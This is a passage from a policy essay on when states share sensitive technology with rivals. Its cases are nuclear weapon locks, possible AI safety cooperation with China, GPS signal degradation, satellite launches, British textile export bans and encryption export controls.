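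A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the correct code, which the national leadership releases only with an order to use the weapon. The first American versions, from the early 1960s, were little more than combination locks and motor-driven switches. Later ones are built deep inside the warhead and disable it after too many wrong codes.

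An environmental sensing device protects against accidents by keeping the weapon from arming until sensors register the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch followed by a fall through the atmosphere. A warhead that rolls off a lorry or burns in a hangar never meets those conditions. The device has to match the flight of a particular missile, so explaining it in detail also reveals how that missile and its warhead behave.

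American officials had recent reasons to worry about both dangers. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft with a single American sentry on guard. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

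### Four decisions about sharing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States shared such technology in some cases but not others. He compared four cases, using archives and interviews with people involved.

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States shared the idea behind basic permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, but kept back the hardware and detailed designs. In December 1962, for example, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, expecting Moscow to take notice. A competent engineer did not need the hardware or designs. The strategist Thomas Schelling said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its weapons, though it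 is hard to tell how much the American information contributed.

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1990s. According to Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos official who visited Chinese nuclear sites, Chinese scientists wanted assistance with an older generation of the devices. The United States never gave it. American officials were unsure how to explain the current devices without revealing too much about their own warheads, and any apparent nuclear help to China was politically difficult after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

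The United States did share ways to guard and count nuclear material with China. In 1998, as part of an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories, American and Chinese scientists built a model storage site in Beijing with American cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system. Officials on each side approved the topics in advance. China was also cautious, and its test-site institute refused to join a seismic experiment that might have revealed the power of past Chinese tests.

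Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos and one of Ding's interviewees, thought these exchanges with China were riskier than those with Russia, because China's programme was less advanced and had more to gain from each one. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that China came late to every area of the cooperation and was "eager to learn". The American and Chinese scientists also had little shared background. One American found that his Chinese counterparts had confused PALs with a different security technique.

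The exchange ended in 1999, after a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox alleged that China had used such contacts to steal weapons designs. Scholars led by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disputed many of the committee's claims, but the laboratories did not resume the programme. China and the United States later opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July.

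Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. American worries about the security of those weapons grew after the attacks of September 2001, and the United States offered help with guarding sites and detecting nuclear material, but withheld permissive action links (PALs). The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so help with the warheads themselves raised legal problems. Some American officials also expected Pakistan to deploy its weapons more readily if it had better control over them. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their arsenal. They later said that Pakistan had developed its own code locks.

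Russia received the most help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it had thousands of warheads and could barely pay the guards. A 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security brought American and Russian weapons scientists together, and Ding follows their cooperation until 2007. The scientists worked on an automated system to track the location and condition of Russian warheads. Because the system connected to the warheads, it had to fit their design, which the Russians could not disclose.

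The Americans could not hand over their own designs either. They had worked with many of these Russians before, including in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory, so they knew enough about how the Russians worked to help without showing drawings. When a Russian team described an approach, an American could tell them it would not work, without saying what the United States had done instead.

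The two sides also designed a way to check warheads without revealing their secrets. A warhead's radiation can reveal the age, mass and composition of its plutonium, and Russian law protected some of that information. The scientists put the detector behind a barrier that hid its measurements and displayed only yes or no results for agreed tests, such as whether a container held plutonium with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, a sign of weapons-grade material. The system shut down if anyone tampered with it. They demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000, but the governments never used it to verify a treaty.

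### Why simple devices are easier to share

Ding explains the four outcomes by the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A simple device can be shared as a concept. The giver reveals almost nothing about its own weapons, and the recipient need not fear a hidden back door because it builds the device from its own parts. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge and must fit the weapon it is built into, so experts from both sides have to work together for a long time. They will do this only if they trust each other, because the work gives each side chances to learn about the other's arsenal.

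This explanation fits the cases fairly well. The United States could describe a combination lock to the Soviet Union without trusting it. It shared complex technology with Russia, whose scientists American scientists knew, and withheld it from China and Pakistan, whose scientists they mostly did not know. The explanation also accounts for why Washington withheld the locks from Pakistan even though it had strong reasons to want Pakistani weapons under firm control, which strategic interest alone does not explain.

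Four cases cannot establish the theory, however. The United States was the giver every time, and the Soviet and Russian cases are not independent, because Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and its scientists. Trust also coincided with other conditions that favoured sharing. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer an enemy, and it wanted American money. Pakistan faced a legal obstacle because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear power, as it does Russia and China. Any of these differences could have produced the same pattern.

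The Chinese request for older PALs is the hardest case for the theory to explain. If those devices were as simple as the ones Kennedy's officials described in public, the theory predicts that the United States could have shared them safely without trust, but it refused. Domestic politics is a plausible reason. Nancy Prindle, who worked on the exchanges for Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, recalled strong opposition inside the government to any cooperation with China. Simplicity seems to make sharing possible, but leaders must still be willing to share.

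The interviews also call for some caution, because scientists who spent years building contacts abroad are likely to think those contacts mattered. But only they can describe what they told their counterparts and what they kept back, and much of the written record is still secret.

### Objections to making an enemy safer

One objection is that help with safety rewards countries for building nuclear weapons. If a government can test a bomb and then receive American assistance, others may expect the same treatment. This was a serious concern with Pakistan, which tested in defiance of American pressure. It hardly applied to the Soviet Union, which had been a nuclear power for more than a decade and would not have disarmed if the United States had withheld locks. The reward is also small compared with the cost of a weapons programme, and a state can limit it by sharing ideas and methods of guarding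 weapons but not warhead components.

Owners of safer weapons may also take more risks. A government that fears theft or mutiny may store warheads away from their missiles. This is inconvenient in a crisis but makes a hasty launch difficult. With reliable locks, the government can send armed missiles to field commanders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. Whether the net effect is good depends on what the recipient would have done without the locks. Kennedy could share with Moscow at little risk because the Soviet Union was deploying more weapons anyway. Sharing with Pakistan was riskier because it was still deciding how to deploy its arsenal.

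Sharing may also hurt leaders politically at home. The Cox committee's allegations ended a programme that had passed on mostly locks, cameras and accounting methods, and one Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, spent about nine months in detention before prosecutors dropped all but one of 59 charges. A leader can avoid some of this damage by keeping an exchange quiet, but secrecy makes it look worse if it comes out. McNaughton's speech avoided this problem because it was public, but only ideas that are safe for everyone to know can be shared this way.

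### A lock for AI

Some American officials have called for an equivalent of the PAL for AI, as did the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, calls for the government to fund ways of stopping unauthorised people from using or reprogramming AI-enabled weapons. It adds that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". The commissioners expected both countries to field weapons that had been tested less than American ones.

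The commissioners cited the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union as a precedent, though they dated it to the 1970s, a decade later than Ding does. They also doubted that AI had an equivalent. An equivalent would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the weapon much better at fighting, and many AI safety methods reduce the risk but also make the weapon much better at fighting.

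RAND gives several examples of AI safety work that can serve other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it to respect Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also train it to carry them out. Research on how models work internally, which aims to show whether they are safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips. A PAL was easier to share because all it did was prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

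Ding's theory adds a second test, whether the method can be shared as an idea. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of cooperation by how much each would advance AI capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. It rates verification research and shared protocols as easier than joint infrastructure or evaluations.

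Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, pass both tests. They mostly record what both sides already know, and each country can apply them with its own staff. They still carry some risk, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

Standards for protecting model weights are closer to a lock. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on general methods while keeping their own security measures secret, as they already do with encryption standards. A Chinese laboratory that followed such a standard would be harder for terrorists to steal from, but also harder for American intelligence agencies to penetrate. The American government may not want that if it relies on the threat of sabotage.

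Evaluations of dangerous abilities are harder to share. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model. The instruction to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Tests of a model's skill in cyberattacks or weapons design can also reveal what the testers know about those subjects. Rivals could more safely cooperate on testing whether models produce false or biased answers.

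Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for instance how much computing power went into training it. Bucknall and colleagues rate it as relatively easy for rivals to cooperate on because the work need not make models more capable. By Ding's standard, some of this cooperation would be hard. Building a device that checks chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, inspectors in a data centre would see its security measures, and each side might suspect the other of building in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. The American and Russian information barrier for warheads shows that a check can hide nearly everything except its result, but its designers had already worked together for years.

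RAND therefore recommends that the United States start with contacts that reveal little, such as exchanges on risk management and on China's existing rules for reporting AI incidents. It accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques themselves, but thinks even a few months of lead time could matter. These contacts would let experts get to know each other before a crisis, but they may not be enough for sharing complex technology, because the Americans who advised Russian scientists in the 1990s had learned how their counterparts worked by solving technical problems with them.

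## Sharing a service while keeping the switch: GPS and satellite launches

A state can withdraw a service, whereas it cannot take back an idea such as the coded lock once a rival has understood it. Under revocable access, the provider lets others use a technology but keeps the equipment, the know-how and the power to cut them off. This lowers p in the earlier inequality, because the provider can stop serving a recipient that turns hostile. It also protects the provider's lead, because using a service teaches people little about how to build one. But users know they can be cut off, and those who distrust the provider have a reason to build their own equivalent, which raises q. The United States faced this problem with the Global Positioning System (GPS), which it opened to the world, and with the satellite launches it offered Europe in the 1960s and 1970s.

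### How GPS worked, and for whom

GPS uses about 24 satellites that broadcast the precise time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites, three to fix its position and one to correct its own clock. A timing error of a millionth of a second makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

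The Pentagon started the GPS programme in 1973 for its own ships, aircraft and weapons. *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), put the cost at more than $10 billion over two decades. The satellites sent an open signal and a more accurate one that the military could encrypt. Military receivers locked on to the open signal before moving to the encrypted one, so American forces needed both.

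Civilian use was part of the plan for GPS from the start. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the 1973 order that created the programme, which told its designers to consider civilian needs, and notes that civilians were already using GPS before 1983. Popular histories often date civilian use to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the White House (1983) promised to make GPS available to civilian aircraft once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. Reagan's promise mattered mainly as a public commitment that airlines and foreign governments could plan around.

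On 25 March 1990 the military began deliberately making the open signal less accurate so that enemies could not benefit from its full accuracy, a practice called selective availability. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing from 2000, explains that the satellites varied their clock signals slightly and broadcast slightly wrong data about their own orbits. The changes followed a code, so military receivers could remove them. Civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, and the error varied in a way that users could not quickly average out.

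The American military stopped blurring the open GPS signal after only about six months. Its forces were preparing for war with Iraq, and many soldiers carried civilian receivers because there weren't enough military ones. The open signal then stayed accurate for everyone, including Iraq, until July 1991.

Civilians also got round the blurring. A station at a precisely surveyed location can compare the position GPS gives with its true position and broadcast the difference. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they can subtract it. This technique, differential GPS, gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing a system for aircraft, so parts of the American government were correcting an error the Pentagon had introduced.

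Pace and colleagues also doubted that the blurring did much to protect the United States. GPS could make missiles such as the Scud 20 to 25% more accurate, but this had no appreciable military effect, and the blurred signal could provide most of the improvement anyway. They worried more about cruise missiles, and thought hostile weapons using differential corrections could appear within 12 to 18 months.

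### Why Washington stopped blurring the signal

One argument for blurring the GPS signal in peacetime was that it would be politically difficult to start blurring it in a crisis, after civilians had spent years coming to depend on an accurate signal. Any service with a global switch has the same problem, because each new user makes the switch politically harder to use.

Foreign users were also considering alternatives to GPS. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that users from Japan to Europe were increasingly reluctant to adopt it as their standard. A provision in the U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from blurring the civilian signal after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan that included other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces.

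In March 1996 President Clinton approved a policy that tried to serve both commerce and defence. Under the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the United States would provide the open signal worldwide without direct charges and promote GPS as an international standard. It intended to stop blurring the signal within a decade, and the Pentagon would develop ways to prevent hostile use without unduly disrupting civilian users. FlightGlobal quoted the American GPS industry's trade council as saying that foreign customers could now "make confident investment decisions".

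Clinton ended the blurring of GPS signals on 1 May 2000, years earlier than most observers expected. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that the error should fall from 100 metres to within 12 metres 95% of the time, and to within 6 metres half the time. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited transport safety, science and commerce. He also said that threat assessments had found minimal risk to national security, and that the military had shown it could deny the signal in a single region.

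Regional denial usually means jamming the open signal around a battlefield while the forces doing the jamming keep using the encrypted one. Because jamming affects only that area, a president can order it without misleading airliners on the other side of the planet. This gave the military a more usable switch than the one it was giving up.

The timing led to speculation. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories that Clinton wanted to undercut Galileo, Europe's planned rival system, win votes at a conference on radio frequencies, or help Al Gore's presidential campaign. It also suggested a more mundane explanation, that the military had studied the question and found it no longer needed the blurring. These motives are compatible. By 2000 differential GPS had made the blurring nearly useless against a competent enemy, so even a small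 chance of discouraging a competitor was reason enough to turn it off.

Some distrust remained, because the satellites could still blur the signal. In 2007 an advisory board chaired by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger argued that building the blurring feature into the next generation of satellites would breed international mistrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That September the government decided to buy the new satellites without the feature, though it kept the ability to jam the signal. The official web page *Selective Availability* describes the purchase decision as making the decision of 2000 permanent.

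### What the United States gained and what it risked

By 2000 people were using more than four million GPS receivers. Officials estimated the market at $8 billion and expected it to reach $16 billion by 2003. Phone networks, banks and power grids had also begun to set their clocks by the satellites. Gleason (2009), in *Galileo*, a dissertation on the European system, cites an estimate that a two-day failure of GPS would cost Europe's transport sector alone €220 million.

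Opening the signal cost the United States little, because its forces needed the satellites anyway. It also did little to shrink the country's lead. GPS was fully operational in 1995, while Europe's Galileo offered its first services in 2016 and China's BeiDou did not cover the whole world until 2020.

Enemies could use the signal too. China apparently relied on GPS to track the missiles it fired towards Taiwan in 1996. Iranian-designed drones, which Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, steer partly by civilian satellite signals. These drones can also use Russian or Chinese satellites, so the United States could not stop them by withholding GPS. The United States had more to lose from hostile use in the 1990s, because the alternatives were poor, but Pace and colleagues rated the threat at the time as minor. Opening GPS succeeded by the goals of the 1996 policy, which is further evidence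 against the claim that a state should never share. But the policy did not keep other powers from building their own systems.

### Did fear of the switch create the rivals?

Pace and colleagues thought GPS was unlikely to face serious competition while it stayed free and reliable, because a free service is hard to compete with. The United States kept it free and reliable, yet within 25 years there were three other global navigation systems. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026), written after the June 2026 cut-off of two American AI models, attributes this to distrust, arguing that the possibility of losing access was enough by itself to make allies and rivals build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

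This explanation does not fit Russia's GLONASS well. The Soviet Union began work on it in 1976 and launched the first satellite in 1982, before Reagan's promise and long before the blurring. It was a military system, and the Soviet Union would never have relied on American satellites in a war. Inside GNSS reports that GLONASS had more than two dozen working satellites in 1996 but only seven about five years later. Russia had as much reason to fear denial in those years as before, but it was short of money, and even let paying foreign customers launch ahead of its own navigation satellites. GLONASS recovered after higher oil revenue improved the state's finances.

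Chinese accounts allege that the United States denied China GPS twice in the 1990s. In 1993 the United States stopped the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship it wrongly suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, leaving it stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, China alleged that the Americans had jammed the ship's GPS, and began work on its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. In 2009 a retired Chinese military official told the South China Morning Post that the army had lost track of two missiles during the 1996 Taiwan crisis because Washington denied it GPS. He called this an "unforgettable humiliation" that had led to BeiDou (Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*).

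Both allegations come from the Chinese side, and work on BeiDou had started two years before the missile launches. In 1983, the Chinese engineer Chen Fangyun had proposed a navigation system using two satellites. China's armed forces would have wanted their own system anyway, since they were planning for a possible war against the United States. The incidents probably made the project seem more urgent and helped to justify spending billions of yuan on it.

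Europe is a better test because its governments were American allies and could use GPS for free. In February 1999 the European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) proposed a separate system, because the safety of European aircraft and ships would depend on satellites Europe did not control and the United States might one day charge for the signal. It also noted that GPS worked poorly in cities and in the far north. The Commission expected the world market to reach €40 billion by 2005 and wanted European companies to have a fair share. It had tried to negotiate a joint system with guarantees against disruption and a European role in control, but the United States refused to share control, mainly for military reasons.

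Gleason used documents and interviews to weigh the motives behind four decisions on Galileo between 1999 and 2007. He concludes that economic motives mattered most in 1999, when transport officials ran the project and defence ministries showed little interest. But he took public statements largely at face value and gave little weight to words such as "autonomy" and "independence". He accepts that counting those words as security motives might reverse his finding for 1999. Prestige became more important by 2007, but he never found it to be the main motive.

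The United States stopped blurring the civilian GPS signal in 2000, which helps to separate Europe's motives for building Galileo. If Europeans had mainly wanted a more accurate signal, much of the case for Galileo would have disappeared. Its commercial case weakened because GPS was free and improving. Britain and Germany held up the project for more than a year while they demanded assurances about private money. Then heads of government and senior military officers pressed the transport ministers to go ahead. Gleason judges that security considerations mattered more from late 2001.

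American opposition may have helped Galileo's supporters. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers with concerns about future NATO operations (AFP, *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, 2001). The letter arrived around the time transport ministers met to discuss the project, and the European Commission called the American action unjustified (Times Higher Education, *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*). The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects (The Independent, *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*). The transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002.

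One American objection was that Galileo's restricted signal for governments would overlap with the new GPS military signal, so the United States could not jam one without disrupting the other. In 2004 the European Union agreed to move its signal. The two sides also made their open signals compatible, so that one receiver could use both. The United States had failed to stop Galileo but kept its ability to jam the European signal in a war zone.

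Private investors were never convinced, and the plan for companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007. The European Union decided to pay for the remaining satellites itself. Pace and colleagues were right that a free service would deter commercial competitors, but governments were willing to pay for control. In 1999 the Commission had estimated the cost at €2.2 to 2.9 billion. French auditors later put Galileo's cost at about $11 billion, or more than $14 billion for 1994 to 2020 if a related system that improves GPS in Europe is included, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*. By their count, it was also 13 years late (Space War's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late*).

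Europe also restricted access when its own interests were at stake. In 2003 it signed an agreement that let China take part in Galileo, but it dropped the arrangement at the end of 2006. Gleason thinks it is reasonable to conclude that European officials feared China would use the technology against them.

Fear of losing access to GPS therefore explains part of the duplication, and it explains Europe's system better than Russia's or China's. Russia and China had military reasons to build their own systems whatever terms the United States offered. Europe also had industrial reasons, but these were not enough to sustain its project when the commercial case failed.

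### American launches for European satellites

Europe had faced a similar choice a generation earlier. In the 1960s the United States was the only Western country able to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator. In 1964 it led the creation of Intelsat, an international consortium that carried telephone calls and television by satellite. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and held more than half the votes. From 1965, American policy was to withhold help that might encourage competing systems.

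France and West Germany decided in 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit and its last launch failed in November 1971. The two governments had to ask the United States to launch the satellites instead. NASA did so in December 1974 and August 1975, on condition that France and West Germany used them only for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat.

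The United States tried to make its terms more predictable. In October 1972 President Nixon announced that it would sell other countries launches for peaceful satellites. But the United States guaranteed launches for international communications satellites only if it or Intelsat had supported the planned system. A European government that wanted to compete with Intelsat would still have needed American consent.

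In July 1973 European ministers agreed to develop a new rocket, Ariane, and France promised to pay more than 60% of the cost. The American conditions were only one reason. France had launched its own satellite in 1965 and had long wanted an independent European rocket, and work on Europa had begun before the dispute over Symphonie. Ministers also had to satisfy several national industries, so the same agreement included a West German-led laboratory for the American space shuttle and a maritime satellite that Britain wanted. Europa's failure had strengthened the argument for buying American launches, which were cheaper and more reliable. But the conditions weakened that argument, because low prices were little help to a government that could not get a launch for the satellite it most wanted to fly.

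The launch case is in one way stronger evidence than GPS. Europeans could only imagine losing GPS, but they had seen the United States restrict their use of Symphonie. In both cases, others distrusted the terms on which a service was shared, so they built their own. Doing so also took money and some further reason. Most countries have neither, so they still depend on someone else's navigation satellites and rockets.

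The conditions protected Intelsat's traffic for a few years, but they also led to a new competitor in launches, the European rocket Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the United States largely stopped using the shuttle for commercial satellites, and many customers turned to Ariane. By the end of the decade, Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

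## Giving up a control that no longer works: textile machines and encryption

Few countries could build a rocket in the 1970s, so American conditions on satellite launches held for some years. Restrictions on knowledge are harder to enforce, because people carry it abroad in their heads, in drawings and in published papers. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its textile machines, and the workers who understood them, at home. The United States tried for more than two decades to keep strong encryption out of exported products. Both governments gave way after the technology had spread, so neither decision clearly disproves the rule "never share". But both restrictions still had some effect when they ended, so they are good evidence on when a partly effective restriction starts to do more harm than good.

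### How Britain tried to keep its machines at home

Britain's first ban on exporting textile machines, in 1696, covered the stocking frame, a knitting machine. An act of 1718 targeted the recruitment of skilled workers, and later acts banned the export of wool and silk tools, then of cotton and metalworking machines. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed the penalties. Anyone who enticed a skilled worker to a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, both doubled for a second offence. Anyone who exported wool or silk tools was fined £200 and forfeited the tools. The cotton ban also covered models and plans. Half of each fine for exporting tools went to whoever brought the case, which gave informers a reason to come forward.

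Britain controlled textile machines for commercial rather than military reasons. From the 1760s British inventors built machines that let one worker spin many threads at once, and foreign mills that relied on hand spinning could not match the price.

Workers took much of the knowledge abroad. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. *A History of Western Society* gives the example of William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who left illegally and built machines in what is now Belgium.

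In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined worker from leaving. According to its resolutions in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, some workers stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they returned. The ban on skilled workers leaving was therefore also keeping some of them abroad. Parliament repealed it that year.

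The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, but exceptions made it weaker and harder to understand. After 1825 the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, could license exports. Its president, William Huskisson, allowed the export of heavy machines, because most of their value was raw material, but not of light, ingenious ones. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a debate from 1841, gives examples of how this worked. James Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, had heard that officials judged a machine by the thickness of its driving screw. "Tools" were exempt from the ban, and these legally included machines for making other machines. One of them cut wire, bent it and set it in leather 300 times a minute, to make the brushes that prepare cotton for spinning.

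Smugglers exported the rest. They took machines apart and sent the pieces out separately, often through the coastal trade. If customs officers seized some pieces, nobody else wanted them, so the owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and ship them again. One exporter passed off 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. The machine makers said smugglers charged 10 to 25% of the price for small machines, 40 to 50% for bulky ones, and 25% on average for a whole cotton mill. The ban had become something like an export tax paid to smugglers.

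In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy traces this decline through the Board's own records and concludes that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post on Jeremy's article, points out that knowledge once held by individual craftsmen moved into small teams and then into machine tools, and that British policy was slow to adapt. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824, as machines were becoming more important, but the rules let the most valuable machines through as "tools".

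### Machine makers against mill owners

Machine makers wanted foreign customers, but mill owners wanted foreign mills to have worse machines and feared that exports would raise the price of machines at home. The mill owners also had a precedent in Scotland, which had once bought all its cotton machinery from Lancashire but soon learned to make its own.

Tennent thought the ban had failed, but he explained better than most of its supporters why it still had value. Continental mills were paying 50 to 75% above the British price for smuggled machines, which made sense only if those machines were much better than local ones. A new linen mill in Ghent cost about £8 per spindle, compared with £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. He warned that free export would give up a temporary advantage, even if foreign machines were certain to catch up eventually.

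William Gladstone, who presented the repeal bill in August 1843 as President of the Board of Trade, thought the advantage had become tiny. He estimated in the debate, recorded in Hansard, that foreign machines as good as British ones cost 20 to 30% more. After repeal, a foreign mill would still pay for transport and import duty, so it would save only 5 to 10%. Since machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods, repeal would lower a competitor's costs by 0.25 to 0.5%.

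Gladstone weighed this against the trade that Britain was losing. Belgian machine exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though he admitted that 1838 was an exceptional year. Machine makers expected at least £300,000 of orders for Lancashire if the government relaxed the law, and no more than a tenth of that if it did not. They stood to gain from the change, but Gladstone had some independent support for their estimate. Belgian machine makers had complained through their ambassador that they were losing business in the types of machine Britain had begun to license. Manufacturers in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery for the same reason.

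The ban also hurt Britain in negotiations. Henry Labouchere, a former president of the Board, recalled a French commissioner telling him that while the ban existed, it was hard to persuade people in France that Britain wanted fair trade.

Charles Hindley, who represented the textile town of Ashton, replied that the government could enforce the ban if it made machine makers register every machine they built. A Belfast linen spinner, whose evidence opponents of the bill quoted, objected to giving foreigners such machines without any concession in return. Britain could indeed have asked for lower tariffs, but a ban that let most machines through gave it little to bargain with. The bill passed its main vote by 96 to 18.

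### How much the British bans slowed other countries

Economists disagree about how far the bans held France back. An American Economic Association (2017) article on economist Réka Juhász's work says that Britain mostly kept its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating, and that France struggled to keep up even with the help of industrial spies. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016) questions whether a porous ban explains much. New England faced the same ban and was using some advanced textile machines before Lancashire did. In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of the technology. British firms would have guarded their methods without any law, so some of the delay attributed to the ban probably came from trade secrecy.

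Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and Slater had copies running in America 21 years later. The American Revolution and cheap British yarn partly explain the delay. By 1840, people abroad could see new British machines with almost no delay. Tennent visited an institute in Berlin that displayed the complex British spinning machines, and staff assured him that new improvements arrived immediately. Foreign mills no longer had to wait for the machines, though they still paid more.

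After repeal, Lancashire's machine makers supplied mills around the world, and the county's cotton industry remained the largest exporter until the First World War. The harm mill owners had predicted did eventually come. Japan built its cotton industry largely on machines from Platt Brothers of Oldham, and in the 1930s it overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth. By then Japan could have bought machines from several countries, and Platt had bought the rights to a Japanese loom.

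### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a computer, the key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The cryptography experts Diffie and Landau estimate in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that a personal computer in 1992 could search them all in about a month. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second.

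| Key length | Possible keys | Full search, 1992 personal computer | Full search, 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 5,500 years | about 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An eavesdropper who tries every possible key will on average find the right one halfway through. The limit on key length therefore determined who could read a message. In the early 1990s, a 40-bit limit kept out a casual snooper but not a government, while nobody could search through 128-bit keys.

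### How the United States restricted encryption

After the Second World War almost all encryption was military, and the United States classified it as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Getting a licence could take months, and companies that sold software through shops often did not know who the customer was. For ordinary dual-use goods, officials considered whether the buyer could get an equivalent abroad. Diffie and Landau note that munitions law did not let officials consider this, so in the earlier inequality officials had to act as if q were zero.

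The knowledge was already public. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Before this, people had to share a key in advance. In their method, each person picks a secret number, combines it with a number that everyone knows, and sends the other the result. Each then combines what arrives with their own secret, and both end up with the same key. An eavesdropper who sees both results would have to undo the calculation, which is impractical if the numbers are large enough.

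The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal control over encryption research. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* recounts how Hellman risked prosecution under arms export law in 1977. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers submit papers voluntarily.

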